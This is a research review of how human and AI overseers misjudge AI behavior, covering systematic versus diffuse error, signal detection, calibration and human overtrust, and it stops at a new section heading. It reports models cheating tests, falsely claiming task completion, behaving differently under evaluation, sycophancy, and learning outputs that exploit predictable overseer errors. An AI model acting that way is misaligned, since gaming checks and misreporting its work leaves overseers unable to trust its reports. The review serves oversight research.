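# Systematic and diffuse errors in overseers' beliefs about AI behavior

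## What makes an overseer's error systematic or diffuse?

An overseer of an AI model is a person, a team or another AI system whose judgment developers use to train, test, approve or monitor the model. Developers need these judgments because much of what they want from a model, such as honesty or sound advice, has no automatic test. Some of an overseer's beliefs about how the model behaves are false. When these errors are diffuse, they fall in both directions, and a developer can average them out by collecting more judgments. Systematic errors fall mostly in one direction, so collecting more judgments of the same kind only makes the developer more confident in a wrong answer.

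People oversee a model at every stage of its life. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, lists curating the training data, supplying the preferences that a model learns from, auditing the finished system and supervising it during tasks. AI systems now share this work. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes it, an "evaluator" model grades the outputs of the model in training against a written set of principles, and developers can build both from the same starting model. People still write the principles and decide that the evaluator is good enough. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight "bottoms out in human judgement".

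The simplest belief an overseer forms is that an answer is correct. Another is that a report is honest, for instance when a coding agent says it has finished the job. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own figures that give some reason to doubt such reports. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed completion in 29% of samples. Overseers also form beliefs about rates, such as that a model rarely does harm. Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned with the "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming, that is, not covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Such estimates rely heavily on tests, and a model may recognize a test and behave differently in it, a problem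 known as *evaluation awareness*.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recount an early case of a false belief. Researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and people judged its attempts from video. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, the evaluators believed that it was holding the ball, and they gave positive feedback for the wrong behavior. Nothing was wrong with what these people wanted. Lang and Forré make the distinction exact by treating behavior as a bundle of features. If feature $k$ is present to degree $\lambda_k$, the evaluator believes it present to degree $\epsilon_k$, and the evaluator values it at $r_k$, then the behavior deserves a score of $\sum_k \lambda_k r_k$ and gets $\sum_k \epsilon_k r_k$. The difference is

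$$\sum_k (\epsilon_k - \lambda_k)\, r_k ,$$

which is zero whenever the beliefs are right, whatever the person happens to value. It grows as a model's work gets harder to follow. Researchers use the name *scalable oversight* for methods meant to let weaker overseers judge the work of more capable models.

To call any of these beliefs mistaken, someone needs *ground truth*, an answer established independently of the overseer. Ground truth is rarely perfect. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on safety-related tasks and used only datasets whose reference labels were at least 90% accurate, so in principle up to a tenth of the apparent mistakes on an item set could come from wrong labels. For some questions, ground truth depends on a choice. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) point out in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that nobody can score an overseer's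 detection of unfair outputs without first picking a standard of fairness. For the safety of a very capable model, ground truth may be unavailable because, as Bowkis and colleagues note, a developer cannot safely release the model where it could do serious damage and wait to see what happens.

### Bias and variance

If an overseer believes a quantity is $b$ and its true value is $t$, the signed error is $e = b - t$, and the *bias* is the average of $e$ over cases. An error is *favorable* if the overseer believes the model is more honest, correct or harmless than it is, and *unfavorable* if the overseer believes it is less so. Favorable errors are positive when the quantity measures good behavior, such as the share of honest reports, and negative when it measures bad behavior. For example, an overseer who estimates that 5% of reports are false when 10% are makes a favorable error of $e = -5$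 percentage points.

The usual measure of how wrong a set of beliefs is, regardless of direction, is the mean squared error. It splits into two parts. Let $\mu$ be the average belief. Then $b - t = (b - \mu) + (\mu - t)$, and squaring and averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}[(b-t)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(b-\mu)^2] + 2(\mu - t)\,\mathbb{E}[b-\mu] + (\mu-t)^2 .$$

The middle term is zero because deviations from an average average to zero. This leaves the variance of the beliefs plus the square of the bias.

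Suppose that a model gives false reports in 10% of its tasks, and two panels of five reviewers estimate the rate. Panel A's estimates are 4, 16, 9, 13 and 8 percent, and panel B's are 4, 6, 5, 5 and 5 percent. Panel A's errors are −6, +6, −1, +3 and −2 percentage points. They average zero, so the panel's mean squared error of 17.2 is all variance. Panel B's errors are −6, −4, −5, −5 and −5. They average −5, so its mean squared error of 25.4 is made up of 25 from squared bias and 0.4 from variance. Someone who saw only the estimates would probably still trust panel B more, because its members nearly agree, while panel A's highest estimate is four times its lowest.

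Averaging makes the contrast starker because it reduces variance but not shared bias. If $n$ overseers have the same bias and their errors are otherwise independent, their average has an expected squared error of $\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}/n$. Panel A's average is exactly 10 only because the example was constructed that way; the average of five new reviewers with the same spread would have an expected squared error of about 3.4. For five new reviewers like panel B's, it would be about 25.1, and it would stay above 25 even with a thousand.

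Panel B's bias cannot be detected from its estimates alone. Adding 5 to each estimate would make the panel right on average without changing the differences between its members. Agreement among raters depends only on those differences, so measuring it cannot reveal a bias that the raters share.

Real overseers can repeat the same errors from run to run. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models audit restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, running every audit three times. Two of the overseers, versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, changed their decision between runs in only about 1% of cases. But when the review excerpts had no label naming the restaurant, these two wrongly rejected between 22% and 37% of the correct recommendations, depending on what else they saw. A developer who checked the overseers' reliability by rerunning the audit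 would have found it close to perfect. Agreement between different kinds of judge needs the same caution. *Testing the Testers* (2025) cites a finding that GPT-4, used as a judge, agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. This suggests that GPT-4 could stand in for a human rater, but it isn't evidence that either was right.

### What counts as repeating a judgment

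A *diffuse error* scatters in both directions without a pattern, so it averages out over many independent judgments. A *systematic error* recurs in the same direction under the same conditions. This distinction is an old one in metrology, the science of measurement. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines systematic error as the part of measurement error that over repeated measurements "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner", and random error as the part that varies unpredictably. JCGM notes that people generally assume random error to average zero.

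Whether an error is systematic or diffuse then depends on what counts as a repetition. An unusually harsh reviewer's error is systematic over a hundred of that reviewer's own judgments, so asking again does not help, but it is diffuse over a hundred different reviewers, because some are harsh, others are lenient, and their errors mostly cancel. A misleading video causes a systematic error even across different reviewers, because everyone who watches it gets the same wrong picture. Running an AI judge many times removes only the randomness in how it generates text. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that an oversight procedure can overcome noise in people's answers by sampling enough of them, but has to ask different questions if the people are systematically wrong on a question.

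### Errors that average zero and are still predictable

JCGM's phrase "varies in a predictable manner" covers a case that the bias alone misses. Imagine a judge who scores answers out of 100 and, whatever their quality, gives long answers 8 points too many and short answers 8 points too few, with some random wobble on top (variance 25). If half the answers are long, the judge's bias is zero. Someone who checked only the average would report that the judge had no lean, and someone who applied the two-part split would file the whole mean squared error of 89 under variance. That would be misleading, since most of it follows the length of the answer. With $x$ for the feature, a finer split is

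$$\text{MSE} = \text{bias}^2 + \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[e \mid x]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(e \mid x)\big],$$

which here comes to 0 + 64 + 25. Averaging over many judges with the same taste removes the 25 and leaves the 64.

If the model now writes only long answers, the bias becomes +8, even though the judge has not changed. The average bias depends on both the overseer and the mix of outputs, and a model in training has a good deal of control over that mix.

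*Testing the Testers*, summarizing earlier work, lists the example's preference for length among the known faults of AI judges, along with a preference of up to 75% for whichever answer comes first. If the better answer comes first half the time, the position preference helps it as often as it hurts it, but a contestant who could choose the order would gain every time. Social scientists who use language models to label text face a related problem. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, warn that imperfect labels can distort the results of a later statistical analysis however accurate the labels look. A few percent of wrong labels can substantially bias the results if the errors cluster on the feature under study.

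Whether anything exploits a predictable error depends on what the developer does with the judgments, and the most consequential use is training. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's outputs, typically by picking the better of two answers to the same prompt. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, because people cannot rate millions of outputs by hand. The original model then produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the original model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. At no point does the procedure consult the truth. It trains toward outputs that people rate highly, and if the raters overvalue length, longer answers earn more reward. If they overvalue agreement with their own opinions, the result may be *sycophancy*, a tendency of the model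 to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. (Selecting highly rated outputs can also pick out lucky diffuse errors, so noise is not entirely harmless here.)

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* expresses this in symbols that fit the definitions above. Let $R$ be the reward that fallible annotators give and $R^*$ the reward that a correct annotator would give, so that $R - R^*$ is the signed error. In some cases this gap does not matter for training. But if a model is sophisticated enough to predict $R - R^*$ from the output, training against $R$ may produce a model that learns to give outputs for which the gap is large and positive. Anthropic compares this to a student who takes tests written by a less intelligent teacher and learns which wrong answers get high marks. The student could not learn this if the teacher's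 errors were unpredictable. Feature-dependent errors can be learned even when they average zero, which seems the best reason to class them as systematic.

### False approvals, false alarms and the threshold between them

Many overseers approve or reject outputs rather than estimate a quantity. Accepting a bad output is a *false approval*, which is a favorable error. Rejecting a good output is a *false alarm*, which is an unfavorable error. The *false approval rate* is the share of bad outputs that the overseer accepts. Researchers often call this the false positive rate, but some, including Chen and colleagues, treat rejection as the positive response, so their false positives are false alarms.

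The table shows three imaginary overseers, each of whom judges 100 bad outputs and 100 good ones.

| Overseer | Bad, rejected | Bad, approved | Good, rejected | Good, approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Trusting | 52 | 48 | 5 | 95 |
| Suspicious | 95 | 5 | 48 | 52 |

The trusting overseer and the suspicious overseer each judge 147 of 200 cases correctly. Their shared accuracy of 73.5% doesn't show that the trusting one approves nearly half of the bad outputs, while the suspicious one rejects nearly half of the good ones.

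Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study judgments made on uncertain evidence, separates what accuracy mixes together. It supposes that each output leaves the overseer with an impression of how wrong it looks. Bad outputs look worse on average, but the two bell-shaped distributions of impressions overlap, so the overseer has to draw a line somewhere and reject whatever falls beyond it. *Sensitivity*, written $d'$, is the distance between the two distributions in standard deviations. The *response threshold*, or criterion, written $c$, is the position of the line relative to the midpoint between them. If $H$ is the share of bad outputs rejected, $F$ the share of good outputs rejected, and $z$ the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, then

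$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)] .$$

All three overseers in the table have a $d'$ of about 1.7, so they can tell good work from bad equally well. Their thresholds are 0 for the even-handed overseer, +0.8 for the trusting one and −0.8 for the suspicious one.

People who work with automated systems can be biased toward or against trusting them. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review, contrasts *automation bias*, uncritical deference to a system, with *algorithm aversion*, distrust of a system that performs better than the person. It describes deference as often the more dangerous of the two. Langer and colleagues propose signal detection theory as the general framework for human oversight because some conditions change how well people detect errors and others change how readily they report them.

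In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the overseers' threshold shifted while their sensitivity changed little. The overseers judged 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended either a restaurant that met all the user's criteria or one that violated exactly one of them. The review that revealed the violation was always shown. The researchers varied the assistant's account of its own work, from none to a long walkthrough that claimed to have verified every criterion. With unlabeled reviews, the overseers caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations throughout, but false alarms rose from 39% with no account to 60% with the most detailed ones, and accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70. The threshold moved from −0.94 to −1.58, while $d'$ stayed between 2.25 and 2.68. Because detection was so close to its ceiling, the estimate of $d'$ depends considerably on the correction for extreme proportions, so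 the rise in false alarms is a firmer finding than the stability of $d'$. The experiment also didn't test how a reassuring account affects overseers when the error is hidden.

A suspicious threshold is not necessarily a policy mistake. Chen and colleagues estimate that the extra false alarms that came with the detailed account would be worth accepting if a missed error were at least about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm. But the resulting rejection rate is a very inaccurate guide to how the model behaves.

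How far an overseer's rejection rate is from the true rate of bad outputs depends on how common bad outputs are. If the overseers in the table each review 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad as in the earlier example, the even-handed overseer rejects 80 bad outputs and 180 good ones. Anyone who read that rejection rate as an estimate would conclude that 26% of the outputs were bad. The trusting overseer rejects 52 bad outputs and 45 good ones, or 9.7% of the total, which is close to the true 10%. So an overseer can have almost no bias about the rate of bad behavior and still accept 48% of bad outputs, because the false alarms nearly equal the misses in number.

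### Calibration and discrimination

Overseers who state their confidence can be assessed on both calibration and discrimination. An overseer is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the judgments it makes with 70% confidence are correct. *Discrimination* is the ability to tell good outputs from bad ones, regardless of how much the overseer trusts outputs on average. An overseer who gives every output a 70% chance of being good, when 70% of them are, is perfectly calibrated but can't identify the bad ones. Another who gives every good output 99% and every bad one 90% discriminates perfectly but is far too confident in the bad ones.

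Researchers usually measure calibration by the expected calibration error, which groups judgments by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. Shi and colleagues lowered the overall calibration error of their AI judges by rescaling the confidence scores, but found that better-calibrated scores did not necessarily separate right answers from wrong ones any better. Most rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, and the AUROC depends only on that order. The AUROC was 0.73 for the stated confidence of Anthropic's Sonnet and 0.68 for that of Google's Gemini. For human committees, they used the level of agreement among members as the confidence score, and the AUROC was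 only 0.64, as one would expect if raters often agree on the same mistake.

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, objects that expected calibration error confounds sensitivity with a general tendency to answer confidently or cautiously. Cacioli ran three language models through 168,000 trials of factual discrimination. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's outputs more random, shifted the threshold and increased sensitivity at the same time. The models' signals for true and false statements also had unequal spreads. The simple formula for $d'$ assumes equal spreads, so when they are unequal, a change in threshold can look like a change in sensitivity.

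An overseer's confidence is most useful when it is lower on the cases the overseer gets wrong, because a developer can then send those cases to someone else. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the average confidence reported by Google's gemma-3-27b was 75.6 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected correct work and 91.3 when it rightly accepted such work. For Alibaba's qwen3-next-80b, the two averages were nearly the same, at 94.4 and 94.9. That model rejected 96% of the correct recommendations when given unlabeled reviews and the most elaborate account.

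## Do people who judge AI answers err in the model's favor?

People who judge AI answers mostly err in the model's favor, at least when the questions are hard and the model's explanations are fluent. In the experiments that measure this most directly, people overestimated how often a language model's answers were right and could barely tell the right answers from the wrong ones. The exceptions come mainly from systems whose mistakes are obvious, which people sometimes judge too harshly.

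### Confidence in a model's answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people in the United States how likely it was that a model's answers were correct. Each participant judged 40 answers, seeing only the question, the answer and any explanation that came with it. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. The researchers compared participants' estimates with the model's confidence, taken from its internal probabilities.

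These are the results for people who saw the models' ordinary explanations:

| Model | Calibration error (model / people) | Overconfidence error (model / people) | AUROC (model / people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 / 0.26 | 0.06 / 0.22 | 0.75 / 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.10 / 0.23 | 0.75 / 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.78 / 0.59 |

Calibration error counts overconfidence and underconfidence alike, so it can't show which way people erred. Overconfidence error counts only the cases where confidence exceeded accuracy, and people had far more of it than the models did. People's scores in the last column are arguably a bigger problem. At 0.59 or 0.60, they were not far above chance, so people learned very little from the explanations about which answers to believe.

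The choice of questions could explain some of the gap, but not all of it. The researchers selected questions to get an even spread of model confidence, which made the set harder than usual for two of the models. GPT-4o correctly answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but only 63% of the ones participants saw, so someone with a fair idea of how good the model normally is would have looked too trusting. But PaLM 2's accuracy hardly changed, from 51% on the full set to 50% on the selection, and the people who judged it had the largest calibration error.

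Steyvers and colleagues showed some participants explanations that varied in length and expressed certainty. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third kind gave no reasons, only a phrase such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and more confident still when the explanation was long. But they didn't get better at spotting wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for none. In signal detection terms, the extra words changed the threshold but not sensitivity. The researchers suspect that RLHF contributes, because people prefer detailed explanations and the training rewards what people prefer.

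People's confidence dropped sharply when an explanation began with "I am not sure". When the researchers kept only the judgments where the explanation's wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's calibration error for GPT-3.5 fell from 0.26 to 0.15 and their AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.69. The researchers tuned the matching rule on the same data, so these gains are probably somewhat overstated. Still, the models had information about their own reliability that their default explanations did not convey.

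On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, slightly less often than the model, which was right on 39% of those questions.

Models rarely volunteer doubt, and when prompted to express a degree of certainty they often express too much. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, found that about 15% of GPT-4o's most strongly worded answers were wrong, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. For the small Llama 3.1 model it was 49%. They then showed bilingual participants hard geography questions with only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. People relied heavily on strong wording in every language. GPT-4o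 hedges more in Japanese than in English, which ought to protect Japanese speakers, but the same people took hedges less seriously in Japanese, and the two differences canceled out. (Relying on an 85% accurate source for trivia isn't obviously a mistake, so this experiment shows the risk better than it shows a bias.)

More recent models' numerical confidence estimates are still too high. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but their answers were right 79% of the time. An overseer who took those estimates at face value would overestimate the models' accuracy by nine percentage points.

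### Twenty minutes of research per question

The participants in these experiments had no chance to check anything. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether time and a search engine would fix the problem. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each worked through 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, they first marked on a slider how likely each of two possible answers was. They then read an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research, without AI tools, they gave a final estimate. One group also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check that answer.

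GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants ended up right 73% of the time with the research questions and 74% without them, a difference well within chance. So a combined 1,700 or so hours of research produced no improvement over siding with the model every time. Participants caught some of its wrong answers, but they rejected at least as many right ones.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. The increase was smaller for wrong answers than for right ones, by a factor of about two in the odds, so participants still distinguished somewhat between the two.

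It is worth being precise about why that drift is an error, since evidence for a false claim turns up all the time. Let $E$ be whatever a search finds. Someone who weighs evidence correctly changes the log odds on an answer by

$$\ell = \log \frac{P(E \mid \text{right})}{P(E \mid \text{wrong})} .$$

Averaged over what searches find when the answer is in fact wrong, this comes to

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid \text{wrong}] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(E \mid \text{wrong})\,\|\,P(E \mid \text{right})\big) \le 0 ,$$

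where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two distributions are and is never negative. Useless research leaves the average where it was, and useful research lowers it. Good research can raise confidence in some wrong answers, but it should not do so on average. In this experiment it did.

Recchia and colleagues discuss two biases that could produce this. One is automation bias, in which people defer to a machine and pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. They cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that automation bias gets worse under mental load. The other is confirmation bias, a more general tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes, whatever the source of the belief. Automation bias would account well for people who accept an answer without checking, but these people did check, so Recchia and colleagues put more weight on confirmation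 bias.

Participants' accounts suggest how this might happen. One, whose confidence in a wrong answer went up, had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". This was weak evidence, because a layperson with 20 minutes to learn about surgery is unlikely to find a contradiction even if one exists. Another participant researched GPT-4's list of questions one by one, expecting a mismatch to expose any error, and everything matched. But a wrong legal conclusion can rest on true statements, and confirming each one makes the conclusion look better. GPT-4's list was also a mediocre guide. When GPT-4 had answered wrongly, domain experts judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to steer a non-expert toward the right answer.

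A third participant couldn't make sense of the research and leaned toward the model because "more often than not, AI is correct". This reasoning is hard to fault, since someone who can't evaluate an answer but knows that its source is right three times out of four should be about 75% confident in it.

There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The experiment had 106 participants, but GPT-4 answered only twelve of the questions wrongly, which is a small sample of the ways a model can be wrong. Whatever misled GPT-4 on those questions may be common on the web, in which case it could have misled an unbiased searcher too. And nobody researched the questions without first seeing GPT-4's answer, so we can't tell how much of the drift came from having seen it.

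### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

An earlier experiment had much more encouraging results. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people question a chatbot freely before answering. On MMLU, people alone and the model alone each got 57% right, but people with the model got 75%. On QuALITY, a set of questions about 5,000-word stories that participants had five minutes to read, people alone got 49%, the model alone 59%, and people with the model 77%. Bowman and colleagues credited the improvement to techniques participants worked out themselves, such as cross-examining the model and restarting the conversation when it seemed to be making things up.

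Recchia and colleagues examined the transcripts and found little sign that cross-examination helped on MMLU. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the right answer and 5.6 when they got the wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. Harder questions take more messages, so this doesn't show that questioning the model did harm. But it led them to suggest that much of the gain might come from a simpler strategy, in which participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise took the model's.

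A rough calculation shows that this could account for all of it. Suppose that people know a share $k$ of the answers and guess among the four options on the rest. Their accuracy alone is then $k + (1-k)/4$, and an accuracy of 57.2% implies that $k$ is about 0.43. If they keep those answers and take the model's on everything else, where it is right 57.2% of the time, they get

$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.572 \approx 0.76 .$$

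The observed figure was 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, since the model probably does a bit worse on questions people don't know the answers to. On QuALITY, the same calculation predicts 72%, and participants reached 77%. That fits Recchia and colleagues' finding of no relation there between the length of a conversation and its success. Participants in that task could ask the model for a quotation and check it against the story.

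Confidence differed between the two tasks in a similar way. With the model's help, average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, and people went from about 3 points underconfident to about 5 points overconfident. On QuALITY it rose from 38% to 75%, which was still slightly below their actual accuracy. On average, then, people were overconfident only on MMLU, where they couldn't check what the model told them. However, these averages come from only four people per task, and the researchers revealed the correct answer after every question, which doesn't happen when someone oversees a new model. They also excluded one participant per task who did far better than the others without help. When the four people's pooled vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was overconfident on both tasks, with 81% of those answers correct on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

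Answering what you know and deferring to the model on the rest is a sensible way to do well on a test, but as oversight it corrects the model only where the person already knows better. That happens less often as models improve, and wherever the person defers, they approve any mistake the model makes.

Recchia and colleagues tried free conversation in a preliminary experiment with 192 people and GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people who talked to it. Showing them the model's arguments for both answers brought them to 73%, which was not reliably different from the model alone.

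### The presumption of honesty

People also tend to believe one another, and psychologists have studied that tendency for much longer. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges who had tried to tell lies from truths without training or special aids. The judges were right 54% of the time, correctly classifying 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

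For these averages, signal detection theory gives a $d'$ of about 0.2 and a threshold of about +0.18. The judges could barely tell truths from lies, and they leaned modestly toward belief. With equal numbers of truths and lies, they would call 57% of the messages honest.

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, explains the lean toward believing in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* by proposing that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion. Without a trigger, Levine argues, the possibility of a lie doesn't even come to mind. Levine once considered this lazy thinking but now considers it useful, because communication depends on it and most people are honest most of the time. In Levine's first experiment, even participants whom the researchers had made highly suspicious leaned toward believing.

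The theory allows for too much suspicion as well as too much trust. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) calls an even split of truths and lies "ubiquitous" in these experiments, but the split is not even in everyday life. If only 10% of messages were lies and Bond and DePaulo's judges kept the same thresholds, they would call about 40% of all messages lies. They would be far too suspicious overall and would still believe more than half of the lies.

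Levine's *Deception and Deception Detection* describes a *probing effect* that resembles what happened to Recchia and colleagues' researchers. People are more likely to believe a speaker who has been questioned than one who gives the same answer unprompted, but they don't judge more accurately. A check that finds nothing reassures people even if it was unlikely to find anything. However, Levine also finds that well-chosen questions do improve accuracy, and that outside the laboratory people mostly discover lies afterward, through a confession or evidence.

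In *Automated Trust* (2026), Levine extends the theory to AI and argues that people don't consider whether its output is true unless something prompts them to. This is an essay, not an experiment, and a machine's answer isn't quite the same as a person's testimony. But if Levine is right, laboratory studies probably understate how much people err in the model's favor, because asking participants how likely an answer is to be correct prompts them to consider whether it is true, and most chatbot users aren't asked.

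Maus, Kieser and colleagues (2025), in *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design*, studied a setting closer to ordinary use. They offered participants in the German Physics Olympiad comments from GPT-4o on their solutions to practice problems. The 38 students who took part gave 64 ratings, and scored the feedback 4.4 out of 5 for correctness on average. Two examiners found errors in 13 of the 64 cases, but only two students mentioned any in their written remarks. On the problem with the most ratings, correct feedback scored 4.3 and incorrect feedback 4.0, a difference that could easily be chance with only nine incorrect cases. The students had some expertise in physics, although they were still learning it. One student gave a rating of 1 because GPT-4o had marked a correct solution as wrong over an unusual choice of axes, an error the student could notice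 without checking the feedback closely.

### When the mistakes are easy to see

The best-known evidence that people judge algorithms too harshly comes from forecasting. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave people a choice between a statistical algorithm and a human forecaster. People who had watched the algorithm perform, and therefore seen it make mistakes, were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human. This pattern recurred across five studies. In one setting, the human forecasts had nearly twice the error of the algorithm's. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the pattern to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

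Later results suggest that seeing an algorithm make a mistake affects people's judgments more than knowing that an answer came from an algorithm. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, had people evaluate answers to economic questions and varied what they knew about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favor the human answers, which counts against the idea that people mark AI answers down just because an AI wrote them. Antoniou tested the effect of the source, not the effect of watching it fail, so this is not a failed replication of Dietvorst and colleagues.

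In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) tracked people's beliefs over time. In their first experiment, 107 people reviewed a face detector's output in three rounds of 30 images. The detector was fake, and the researchers had set its accuracy at exactly 80% in every round. Some participants only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also corrected mistakes by deleting and redrawing the boxes around faces. Mistakes such as a box around something that isn't a face are very easy to see.

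Estimates of the detector's accuracy fell between the first round and the third. The people who had corrected mistakes also had a more negative view of how the system had changed, although it hadn't changed. Honeycutt and colleagues think that fixing an error makes it more memorable. Their abstract reports that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but in this experiment trust did not differ significantly between the groups, and the difference in estimated accuracy was borderline ($p = 0.05$).

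The researchers then ran the same design with a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, again with 80% accuracy. This time people thought the program was getting better, first in a group of 144 online workers and then in a group of 94 students who saw the passages in varying orders. Yet these participants could recognize most of the mistakes, because the researchers had excluded anyone who recognized fewer than 75% of them.

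So noticing errors is not enough to turn people against a system. Honeycutt and colleagues believe the difference comes from how subjective the feedback was. The program highlighted the five words that had contributed most to each decision, and which words matter is partly a matter of opinion, unlike the location of a face. But the highlighted words were also a kind of explanation, and in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, explanations raised people's confidence whether or not the answer was right. Because the design changed both the subjectivity of the feedback and the presence of an explanation, it can't separate their effects. The results do show that beliefs about an unchanging system can drift in either direction, depending on what judging it involves, but a falling estimate doesn't prove that people ended up below the true 80%.

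Letting people adjust a system seems to reduce their aversion to it. Honeycutt and colleagues cite earlier work in which even minimal control made people more willing to use an imperfect algorithm. Greater willingness doesn't show whether their beliefs about the algorithm became more accurate.

### Difficulty and expertise

Overseers tend to err in the model's favor on hard questions and against it on easy ones, because confidence usually varies less than accuracy does. Suppose an overseer is 70% confident when a model is right 70% of the time, but their confidence moves only 3 points for every 10 points of accuracy. On questions the model gets right half the time, the overseer's confidence is 64%, which is 14 points too high. On questions it gets right 95% of the time, their confidence is 77.5%, which is 17.5 points too low. Psychologists call this the *hard-easy effect*, and *Confidence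 Calibration in Large Language Models* documents it in models' confidence in their own answers. The results of Steyvers and colleagues are compatible with it. People's overconfidence error was smallest for GPT-4o, which got the largest share of its questions right, although the question format also differed.

In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators assessed several models over three rounds of increasingly demanding tasks. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues such as fluency and failed to catch well-written wrong answers. The study is largely qualitative and does not estimate the size of the effect.

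The effect of expertise depends on whether people have it or only think they have it. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% had a calibration error of 0.289 when judging the model on that topic, compared with 0.292 for those who rated it lower. People who overrate themselves can even err against the model. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju with 249 people, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice that they should have accepted.

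Real skill does seem to help. Recchia and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments on people working with AI systems. The combination beat both the people and the AI when the people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, so people were overruling good answers, accepting bad ones, or both. This suggests that people need to know roughly as much as the system to tell when it is wrong.

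That condition is a problem when models know more than their overseers. The experiments with language models provide little evidence about how specialists would do, because most participants were laypeople. The experiments also used models from 2022 to 2024. Today's models make fewer mistakes, which by itself would shrink a favorable bias or even reverse it, but would not help people find the remaining mistakes.

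## Does training on human approval turn diffuse errors into favorable ones?

Training on human approval can produce favorable errors even if the raters have no bias. Selecting the outputs that people rate highest tends to select ones they overrated by chance. Training can also teach a model to produce whatever earns approval, whether or not the approval is deserved. The selection effect follows from simple probability and is fairly easy to correct, but the learning effect is harder, and the best-known experiment on it has serious problems.

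### The optimizer's curse

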